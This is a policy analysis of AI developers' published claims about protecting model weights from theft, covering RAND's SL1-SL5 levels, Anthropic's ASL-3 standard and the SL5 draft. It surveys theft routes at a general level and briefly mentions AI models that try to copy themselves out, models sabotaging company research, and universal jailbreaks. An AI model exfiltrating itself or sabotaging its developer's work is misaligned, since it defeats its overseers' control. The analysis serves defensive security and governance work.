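# AI developers' statements about their own security as a basis for government decisions

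## Security claims and the government decisions they might inform

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, publish statements about how they guard those models against theft. Some list procedures and equipment. Others promise improvements or cite the scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5) on which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, ranks protections by the strongest attacker they would probably stop. Governments have begun to ask about model security too. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, demanded that leading developers explain how they prevent theft. In June the US government had ordered one developer to cut foreign nationals off from its two most advanced models. Officials need to know whether they can base decisions like these on what a developer has written about itself and, where they cannot,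 what someone else would have to check first.

### What a thief would take

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts, over enormous quantities of data, until the model performs well. The finished weights hold nearly everything gained from the developer's money, data and computing time.

Almost all of a model's cost goes into making the first copy. RAND gave reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of use. Newer models have overtaken both, but the argument does not depend on the exact sums. A thief who has the weights needs only computers to run the model on and knowledge of its architecture (the structure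 the weights fit into), which the thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves.

A developer also cannot control or recover a stolen copy of its model. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machines. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern Meta and the French company Mistral.

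Protecting weights therefore takes much more than network security. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. Attackers can get in through a network by exploiting outdated software, using a password that an employee gave away, or finding a forgotten second copy of the weights on a less protected server. They can enter a building and plant a device, such as a $180 USB cable that can give them full remote control of a computer. They can exploit suppliers' code, equipment or access. They can also bribe or blackmail staff, or get hired themselves. The experts broadly agreed that insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who could steal weights or be used by others to steal them, are a significant source of risk.

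RAND observes that strength against one type of attack does not protect against the others, so nobody can judge a developer's security posture (all its technical, physical and personnel protections at a given date) by its strongest part. RAND also observes that the most capable intruders usually stay hidden for years, so a developer that has found no breach may still have had one, and may sincerely say that its weights are safe.

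### Four kinds of statement

In a description of practices, a developer lists its controls, meaning specific protective measures. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps such a list online, dated October 2024. It includes requiring more than one person to approve access to weights, planting fake weights as bait for intruders, sweeping for surveillance devices, and having outside experts simulate theft by insiders. The company called the list non-binding, wrote that many of the measures were already in place, and limited the detail to avoid helping attackers. An inspector could check each item, but the list does not include an assessment of whether the measures together would stop any particular attacker.

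Commitments concern the future, and developers usually make them in a safety framework, a published policy that links what a model can do to the protections the company will apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers' policies and lists the security of model weights among the components they share. Developers can change their commitments, however. In May 2025 Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its security standard at the time did not promise to protect against. In its earlier policy, the company also promised to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Anthropic logs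 these changes publicly, so officials can at least follow them.

A claim to have reached a security level, such as "we meet SL3", gives a conclusion without the evidence for it. Companies tend to hedge the wording. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that one major developer's framework referred to controls "generally aligned with" RAND levels SL2 to SL4 but did not specify the measures, because the developer expected them to change substantially.

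An attestation is a self-assessment (a developer's own judgement of its security) signed by a responsible officer who can be liable if it is false. Suppose a company's head of security signs a form for a regulator declaring that on 1 October no employee acting alone could have copied the weights. The company could make the same statement in a blog post, but signing the form can make the head of security personally liable if the statement is false.

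One document can mix several kinds of security statement, which a hurried reader can easily confuse. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of existing protections, sets itself further targets that are "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for more dangerous models. Anthropic does not claim there to have reached SL4, though an official who found the phrase in a search might think it does.

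### What a government might do with them

The mildest of the three actions at issue is a demand that a developer hand over information or correct a fault. The European Commission made such a demand in August 2026, when it first used its enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said she wanted to know how developers stop humans, or AI, from stealing their models. A company that does not answer risks a fine. Reports differ on how many companies had to answer the security questions. Euractiv reported that these went to some makers of the most advanced models, and that more than 30 companies received a separate copyright demand. Borak (2026), relaying a Commission spokesman, reported that more than 30 received requests about safety, security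 and training. Officials were still reviewing the replies as of 11 October, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request does not in itself establish a breach.

A government can attach security conditions to a licence or contract that a developer wants. For example, a ministry might buy a model only from a supplier that requires two people to approve any access to the weights, and keep the right to cancel if the supplier drops the practice. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sketches a fuller version, in which US agencies would buy only from developers that an outside assessor had examined. Purchasing conditions like these bind only companies that want to sell to the government.

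A restriction forbids or limits the training, release or export of a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including the company's own employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter, which told the company that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models. Restrictions and licensing are closely connected, because an export licence requirement works as a ban until the government grants a licence.

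Statements about the security of weights do not seem to have prompted that order. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics and that, as it understood the matter, officials had learned of a way to get round the model's refusals. This is only the company's account. Anthropic's commitments did play a part in the lifting of the order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the restriction if Anthropic fell short, but Sobhan's summary does not make clear what would count as falling short on security risks.

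### When a disclosure can change a decision

A disclosure is decision-relevant if an official would act differently were its content different. That takes five conditions.

1. The claim has a definite meaning, so that two competent people with the same facts would agree on whether it is true.
2. It is reliable: the official has some reason to believe it besides the developer's word.
3. A threshold exists. Somebody has settled what counts as too little.
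4. An authority has the power to act on a shortfall.
5. The authority can carry out the remedy in time, which here means before a theft makes it pointless.

A developer's claim can change a decision only if all the conditions hold. Mitch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying seven American security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The regimes that worked had four elements: an institution with the capacity to run the regime, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one element was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps. These elements correspond roughly to the last four conditions. Definite meaning has to come before all of them, because nobody can verify or enforce a requirement that readers understand differently.

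Reliability is the most disputed condition, and some invented figures show why. Suppose that half of all developers meet some standard, and that 95 in 100 of those publish a claim to meet it. If 80 in 100 of the rest publish the same claim because they face no penalty for doing so, an official who reads it should raise the probability that it is true from 50% to only 54%. If punishing false claims cut the 80 to 20, the probability would rise to 83%. But punishment deters only developers who know or suspect that their claim is false. If 50 in 100 of the substandard developers honestly believe that they comply and publish the claim, liability cannot raise the probability above about 66%, and any further gain requires somebody to test the defences. The real proportions would have to be measured.

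### One sentence put to the test

Take an invented but realistic sentence: "our security is aligned with SL3."

A company's claim that its security is "aligned with" RAND's SL3 has no definite meaning. It could describe a company that has adopted every measure on RAND's list for that level, one that has adopted most of them, or one that consulted the list when planning. RAND gives the level both a goal (the system would probably defeat criminal syndicates and insiders) and a benchmark list of measures, and a company could adopt every measure and still miss the goal. RAND's researchers call the benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The claim is also undated, and "our security" is vague. Weights need protection during training, in research, in internal use, in the public service and on the premises of customers who run the model themselves, and the claim could be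 true of one of these and false of another.

An AI developer's statement about its own security is not reliable when it comes without evidence, an assessor or a signature, because a company with poor security would have the same reasons to publish it as a company with good security.

The sentence also comes with no threshold, so an official cannot tell whether it is good news. It would be reassuring if a rule required SL3, but close to an admission of noncompliance if the rule required SL4, which Anthropic recommends to the industry for models that could automate the work of top research teams.

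Whether an authority has the power to act depends on the country, and the wording of a security claim cannot settle it. Finding a remedy that is both quick and effective is also difficult. More than six weeks passed between the Commission's questions and the review of the answers. The US order of June took effect within hours, but a ban on release or foreign access leaves the weights on the developer's servers, where they can still be stolen. Better security would address that risk directly, but it takes time. RAND warned in 2024 that adequate protection would require companies to start investing then, and to invest well more than they were on course to. An official who wants to act before a more valuable set of weights exists would have to intervene before training, when there is least to inspect.

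A developer could write a much better statement of the same length. For example, it could say, "On 1 September 2026 no employee acting alone could copy the weights of any model we had trained, and an outside firm tried and failed to do so in August." This has a fairly definite meaning, and an officer's signature and the firm's report would make it more reliable. The government would still have to supply the threshold, the authority and the remedy.

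### How much checking a claim needs

Some people hold that published claims suffice if the law punishes false ones. They argue that developers know their own systems best, that disclosure is cheap, and that it does not require the state to hire scarce security experts. OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy think tank, OpenAI has proposed writing the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and overriding state law. The proposal would also strengthen the federal centre that evaluates models, so OpenAI does not rely on disclosure alone. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour industry-led standards alongside government oversight.

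Others want independent checks. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone is not enough, because many of the important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret, and because self-assessment by companies has a poor record in other industries. They propose private auditors with deep access to non-public information. They concede that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and that the most demanding audits, which could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

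A third group prefers government inspection, with site visits and the state's own penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in). Mitch and colleagues compared four approaches and rated this one highest for the security it would achieve and the likelihood that companies would comply. They also rated it the most burdensome for industry. The ratings are judgements based on case studies and interviews, and no country has yet tried such inspections on AI developers.

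Some people also argue that security disclosures should not drive government decisions at all. Preventing theft of a model's weights does not prevent all harm. Someone with an ordinary account can misuse a model whose weights are secure, and protecting weights is pointless once the developer has published them. Detailed disclosures might also help attackers, though this objection applies mainly to public disclosures, since developers can give details to inspectors confidentially. A harder problem is that if admitting a weakness brings restrictions and a vague assurance brings nothing, developers will learn to write vague assurances. Officials who want to use these statements would need to find a way to make vagueness worse for developers than honesty.

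## The RAND security levels and what claiming one asserts

RAND's researchers defined security levels such as SL3 by sorting attackers into five classes, listing the ways to steal model weights, asking experts which classes could use each one, and working out what protection each class would call for. To understand a developer's claim to meet SL3, an official therefore has to know which attackers that level covers.

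### Attackers and their routes

RAND ranks attackers by operational capacity (OC), a single scale that combines the people, money, time and existing equipment behind one operation. OC1, the lowest class, is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. OC5, the highest, is a state project comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The class depends on the effort behind the particular operation, so a skilled criminal group may belong to OC3 when it pursues one company for months and to OC2 when it makes opportunistic attempts on many. Two years later, RAND reprinted these definitions without change in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

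The 38 ways to steal weights fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the access control system, and going around it. The other five are attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers; unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps; physical entry; attacks through suppliers; and human intelligence, such as bribery. RAND kept a way on the list if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public.

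The experts then estimated how well each class of attacker could use each route. RAND condensed their answers into scores from 1 (a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). Tricking employees into giving up access scores 3 for an amateur and 5 for a criminal syndicate. Bribery scores 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 for OC3. Planting a job applicant scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. For OC5, 20 of the 38 routes score 5.

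The experts assumed a target with only basic protection, roughly SL1, and counted an attack as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of stealing a well-defended developer's weights. RAND also calls the scores rough averages. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and they agreed much more about the three weaker classes than about states, so the lower half of the scale is better supported than the upper half.

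RAND used the scores to help decide the security level at which each protective measure belongs. A measure against an attack route first appears at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on that route. Side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a machine's radio emissions, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so protection against the simplest of them first appears at SL4. Nine routes in the table score 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states (RAND's text counts eight). A company that has worried only about criminals may never have considered those routes.

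### The five levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The measures in the table are a small selection.

| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | What that attacker can spend on one operation | Some measures in RAND's 2024 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; a log of access to sensitive assets; internal security reviews |
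| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; a guarded data centre; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval by more than one person; tests of insider theft |
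| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store; occasional integrity tests of employees; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers of security |

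### The goal and the benchmark

The second column of the table gives each level's goal, and the last column gives examples from its benchmark, which is RAND's estimate of the minimum measures needed to reach that goal. A developer that says "we meet SL3" may mean that it has reached the goal or that it has met the benchmark.

A developer can claim to meet the goal of a RAND security level without adopting every measure in its benchmark. Suppose a company keeps its weights on a network of its own design, has not adopted a third of RAND's SL3 measures, and believes that no syndicate or employee could get the weights out. It can claim SL3 in good faith. RAND's researchers accept that the best arrangement for a particular organisation may differ from the benchmark, and they offer the list as a way to spot companies that consistently fall short, as opposed to companies that reach the same goal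 slightly differently. An official who assumed from the claim that the company had two-person approval and regular penetration tests, because both are on the list, might be wrong.

An inspector can check whether a company requires two-person approval, but deciding whether a syndicate's attack would probably fail also requires a judgement about syndicates, on which well-informed people differ. RAND's experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Two companies with identical protections could therefore claim SL3 and SL5 respectively, and each could find a respectable expert who agreed.

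The goals also guarantee less than they seem to. RAND defines SL4 as a system that can "likely" thwart "most" standard operations by leading state agencies, without putting a number on either word, and says that the top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 such operations a year. If a system defeats 90% of these operations, it meets the "most" condition. But if ten operations target it and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The true figure would probably be lower, because real operations against the same defences tend to succeed or fail together. Still, a system could satisfy the definition and have its weights stolen. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations.

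### What the 262 controls change

RAND's first benchmark for SL3 had about 40 items beyond those inherited from SL1 and SL2. Some referred to outside standards that an auditor could apply, such as the US rules for contractors who hold sensitive government information. Others, such as "effective honeypots" (decoys that expose intruders) or a team of test attackers with "substantial funding", needed interpretation, even though RAND described its measures more fully in an appendix.

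RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, contains a much more exact list of 262 controls, adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months.

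With a numbered list, a developer can state partial compliance exactly. Instead of "aligned with SL3", it could say "we operate 240 of the 262 controls, and here are the 22 we lack", and an auditor could check both lists. Which controls are missing would matter more than how many, because a single gap may leave the weights exposed. Officials could also use the timetable to plan. A government that required SL3 from a developer starting near the bottom should expect to wait most of a year, and would need to protect the weights some other way in the meantime.

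A company that claims SL3 now might mean the list's 262 controls, the 2024 benchmark or only the goal, so an official should ask which. A claim made before 25 August 2026 cannot refer to the 262 controls.

Even with the new list of 262 controls, meeting a security level's benchmark does not guarantee that a company meets the level's goal. The list gives officials good evidence of what a company does to protect itself, but weaker evidence of which attackers it would stop.

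### The SL5 draft, and SL4 in between

Engineers have begun to specify SL5, the highest level, but nobody can yet reach it. RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that achieving it was not currently possible. Nevo, their lead author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the most capable states' priority operations. A developer that claims SL5 today is either describing a plan or using the term loosely.

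The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its technical side has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers. In March 2026 it published the first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as buildings and hardware, so that a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

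In their design, the developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The machines that handle weights directly sit in separate enclaves, each inside a single facility, where only approved and cryptographically signed code may run. A physical limit caps how fast data can leave an enclave, and staff must carry larger amounts out on encrypted storage devices. The limit works because the weight files of frontier models are large, and had already reached terabytes in 2024. A thief could copy one terabyte in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, but would need about three months over a 1-megabit one.

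The draft would also have facilities follow parts of ICD 705, the American standard for rooms that hold the government's most sensitive intelligence, with shielding against radio emissions and double-door entrances that stop an intruder from following an employee in. It would sort staff into five tiers by what they can access, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher tier. Only the top tier could enter the protected areas without an escort, and only under a two-person rule.

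An inspector could check many of these requirements, such as whether a room has the specified shielding. Thiergart and colleagues wrote them as additions to the same NIST catalogue that RAND adapted for SL3, so auditors who know the catalogue could work with both sets of requirements. But the draft lets the developer decide which of its models need SL5 protection. The parts of the building standard that apply also depend on which threats the developer prioritizes, and its own security chief or site manager would accredit the facility.

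The task force says it does not know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. If the links cannot, developers might be unable to train one model across several sites. Commercial AI chips also fall short of what the task force wants. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and chip makers do not design their chips' protections to withstand physical attacks.

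Neither document covers SL4, the level that Anthropic recommends to the industry. Unless a developer names another list, a claim to SL4 refers to the 2024 benchmark. An auditor could check parts of it, including compliance with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. Other parts require judgement. RAND recommends four independent layers of security, but two layers that the same administrator can switch off are arguably one. RAND also recommends confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip processes it, but only "when available", and in 2024 it considered the technology not yet ready for production use. Its experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most, and about whether limits on output speed are useful or ruinous.

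Even with a perfect list for SL4, developers and auditors would not know which level a threat calls for. The same agency can carry out operations that SL4 should stop and operations that only SL5 should stop. The difference is how much priority the agency gives the operation, which neither a developer nor an auditor can observe. A company may be right that its weights are safe from a foreign service's routine work without knowing that the service has made the company a top priority.

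### Which weights, and safe from whom

A security level describes the protection of a particular system, and a developer has many systems. A claim needs to identify the models it covers, since a company may guard its newest model closely and last year's model less so. The claim also has to cover every copy of those models. On RAND's feasibility scale, stealing a forgotten, less protected copy scores 3 for syndicates and 5 for both classes of state attacker, so a company that doesn't know where all the copies of a model are cannot honestly claim SL3 for it.

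A claim to meet a security level may also be true of a site in one country and false of a site in another. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers concerns a foreign country trying to steal weights secretly. Protecting weights is much harder for a company based in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power within its borders, and presumably also for a company that runs a data centre there.

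Developers often keep and run their models in other companies' data centres, which raises a similar problem. At SL1, RAND relies on the physical security that cloud providers already have. At SL3 it expects suppliers to be about as secure as the developer itself, and its researchers extend the point to "the air conditioners". A developer's statement about its own offices, staff and software can be accurate without covering the technicians who have physical access to the machines that hold the weights. An official should ask whether the claim includes those technicians and, if so, how the developer knows that it is true of them.

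The treatment of insiders can change the meaning of a claim more than any other detail. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Nevo has criticised Google DeepMind on this point, for planning only SL2 for models that could help someone cause mass casualties. SL3's benchmark combines measures against insiders with measures against outside hackers, so a company that could stop every cybercrime syndicate but not a senior researcher on its own staff has not reached SL3. Companies can still leave some staff out of what they promise, as Anthropic did with its change of May 2025.

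"Insider" needs a definition too. An angry employee acting alone falls under OC3. An employee bribed or planted by a foreign intelligence service is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, backed by that service's money and expertise, and SL3 does not cover such a person. AI models that work inside the company may also count as insiders. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, though their first draft has no measures specific to it. To make a usable claim, a developer would state how many people and automated systems have access to the weights, and whether any one of them could copy the weights alone.

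### Why a claim expires

A security claim needs a date because it can become false even if the developer changes nothing. Each level aims to stop certain kinds of attackers, and attackers improve. RAND's scores estimate what attackers could do at the time, and its researchers said that seven of the 38 attack routes could change very rapidly. Those seven are two ways of obtaining passwords or other access and all five attacks specific to AI.

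Software security declines fastest. RAND counted almost 30,000 reported vulnerabilities of the most serious grade over a decade, or about eight a day. Each one that affects a developer's systems leaves an opening until somebody installs the fix, and some people never do. The theft of data from LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords, began with a flaw in a program on an employee's personal computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. A developer that met SL3 in January and then neglected its updates could drop well below it by summer, even if none of its policy documents had changed.

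Attackers can also become more capable in general. Nevo expects AI to strengthen less well-funded attackers in particular, and warns that they may adopt new tools faster than defenders, who often have to evaluate and approve a tool before using it. This is a forecast, and AI also helps defenders. But if Nevo is right, there would be more OC3 attackers. RAND defines an OC3 operation as one comparable to ten experienced professionals working for months, so if software let three people do the work of ten, those three would become an OC3 attacker.

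In the earlier example, ten independent operations, each with a 10% chance of success, had about a 65% chance of producing at least one theft. If better tools doubled each operation's chance to 20%, that probability would rise to 89%. If the tools instead doubled the number of capable groups, each still with a 10% chance, it would rise to 88%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that an official should worry about the number of capable attackers as much as about their skill.

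RAND did not attach an expiry date to its levels, and no single date would suit them all, because a list of controls goes out of date more slowly than a judgement about attackers. If a developer says on 1 October that it operates 262 named controls, that is a fact about that day, and an inspector can check later whether the controls are still running. If the developer also says that a syndicate would probably fail, it is making an estimate, which it ought to revisit whenever attackers show a new ability or it trains a more valuable model.

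### A second scale for research ideas

RAND has since extended its scale beyond weights. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, drawing on 20 experts, published five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. The levels correspond to the same five attacker classes. Protecting these insights matters because better algorithms have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. A thief with enough computers and engineers could also use a stolen training method in every model they build afterwards, whereas stolen weights give them only one model.

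Insights are harder to guard than weights because many of them fit into a sentence, so a cap on outgoing data doesn't protect them. The report lists 44 ways insights could leak, including some that would hardly matter for a file of several terabytes, such as reading a colleague's screen, getting an employee to talk, or learning from someone who has left the company. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL5 that could mean no remote work, restrictions on travel, and on-site housing.

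The new scale is meant to supplement the old one, and a company may reasonably choose a different level on each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer at level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. That developer could truthfully announce that it had reached "RAND level 4" even though a moderately determined criminal group could steal the method for building its next model.

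## What developers say about their own security

A developer can argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe either because it lacks dangerous abilities or because the company's safeguards stop dangerous people from using them. Until 2025 the leading companies made the first argument. That year Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all announced that their most capable models might help extremists make biological weapons. The second argument works only if the model's weights are secure, because anyone who steals them can strip out the safeguards. AI Lab Watch is a blog that follows and often criticises the companies' safety practices. Its post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares what the four then said about theft.

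The table's entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are based on that blog and describe the situation in 2025. The entry for Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is based on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is.

| Developer | Document and date | Attackers the security should stop | Attackers left out | Attained, promised or recommended | Evidence offered |
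|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Report on its ASL-3 standard, May 2025 | Hacktivists, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, untargeted state attacks, employees with no access to systems that process weights | State programmes that target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level means, employees who have access or can request it | Attained | Named controls, share of staff in security, certificates, mention of audits |
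| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | For the most dangerous models, well-resourced attackers, "roughly in line with RAND SL4" | Attackers bound by a credible shared safety regime | Recommended to the industry; the company itself promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Periodic Risk Reports |
| Anthropic | Risk Report, August 2026 | Cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies | Sophisticated insiders, states using novel attacks | Attained | Ten named controls, with caveats on six of them redacted |
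| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework and statement on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 2025 | At SL2, professionals looking for an easy target | Stronger attackers, by implication | SL2 attained; up to SL4 recommended for more capable models | None |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework and statements on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Not named | Not named | High standard attained, by implication; Critical standard promised | A list of security themes |
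| xAI | Statement on Grok 4, August 2025 | "A motivated non-state actor" | States, by implication | Attained | None |

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have also published safety frameworks. METR lists all three among the companies whose policies set capability thresholds, and found that 11 of the policies it compared address the security of model weights. An official can learn from such a policy what a company plans to do once a model crosses a threshold, but needs a statement of the company's current security measures to know what protects the weights today.

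These policies also change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. An official who quotes a safety framework should therefore give the version number and check whether later versions still contain the quoted sentence.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic ranks its protections on its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers do not match RAND's. AI Lab Watch, for example, likens ASL-4, as Anthropic once planned it, to RAND's SL5. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 into force for a new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed this much protection. The security half of the standard requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

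Anthropic said that it had introduced more than 100 new controls, and it described four in some detail. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This is the same idea as the physical cap in the SL5 draft, though Anthropic called its version preliminary. Employees who need access to weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission later expires. Company devices run only approved software. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature.

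Anthropic gave more detail about these measures than evidence that they are enough. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, just inside the expected range of 5% to 10% given in its standard, but the company decides which roles are adjacent. It also listed certificates such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, for which outside auditors check how a company manages information security. Many ordinary software companies hold the same certificates, and the auditors do not have to assess whether a criminal syndicate could steal a frontier model's weights. Outside auditors had also reviewed the first design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested improvements. Anthropic did not report what testers found when they tried to break in, and it wrote that it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

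### The change to the insider clause

Until May 2025, the ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded only one kind of insider from the threats it covered: the "highly sophisticated state-compromised" employee, who works for a capable foreign intelligence service, willingly or not. On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones, calling the change "a minor revision" to a footnote. The same month, it announced that it had implemented the standard.

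Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. Such an insider has permanent access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, while a basic insider has no access, permanent or temporary. The standard therefore covers employees who would first have to break in, but not those best placed to take the weights, even if they are unskilled. A company could meet the standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3.

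Anthropic gives its reasons in the policy's changelog. It argues that the weapons risk comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets round a model's safeguards) is more likely to cause this than theft. It adds that few employees could steal a model, so they hardly change the risk. For models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it says the main worry is that the models might sabotage the company's work, a risk that does not depend on theft.

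The first reason compares how likely a jailbreak and a theft are, but leaves out how long the danger from each lasts. Anthropic aims to repair its defences against a new jailbreak within days to weeks, whereas nobody can repair a stolen copy. Suppose a jailbreak works for three weeks, a stolen and published model stays dangerous for a year before freely available models catch up with it, and the same number of people use each. The jailbreak would then have to be about 17 times as likely as the theft to do the same harm. It may be, but the argument depends on an estimate that the changelog doesn't give. The argument also depends on how often a thief would publish the weights, because few people would use a stolen model that the thief kept private.

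The second reason depends on how many employees have access or can ask for it, and Anthropic's report does not give the number. AI Lab Watch calls the exclusion dubious, arguing that it probably covers many employees and that an outsider can often hack an employee and use that person's access. If so, criminal groups that Anthropic says it can stop might get in through the insiders it excludes from that claim.

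Two-party control is the natural reply to this objection, since a criminal who takes over one engineer's account still needs a second person to approve the request. But if the control covers every route to the weights, it also stops the engineer acting alone, and Anthropic would have had less reason to exclude that engineer from its promise. The admitted exceptions and bypasses may explain the exclusion. An official could settle much of this by asking how many people can reach the weights without a second approval.

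AI Lab Watch suspects that Anthropic changed the clause because it could not meet the old one in time. The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit if Anthropic had read its own footnote closely for the first time because it was about to be held to it. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

People who have studied the standard disagree about what it covers even after the May change. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), points out that the corporate espionage teams in scope include those at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic runs its models partly in other companies' data centres, where staff have physical access to the machines. On one reading, the change put this threat out of scope, while on another the standard covers data-centre staff who have no authorised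 access to weights, and Anthropic meets it. Anthropic requires its partners to adopt equivalent controls, including multi-person approval and protection against insiders. But a claim about "corporate espionage teams" has no definite meaning until Anthropic says whether its own suppliers count.

### What Anthropic promises in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) no longer lists required controls for future levels, an approach the company had come to find "overly rigid". It instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument should cover. This leaves room to adapt but makes compliance harder for outsiders to verify, and Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

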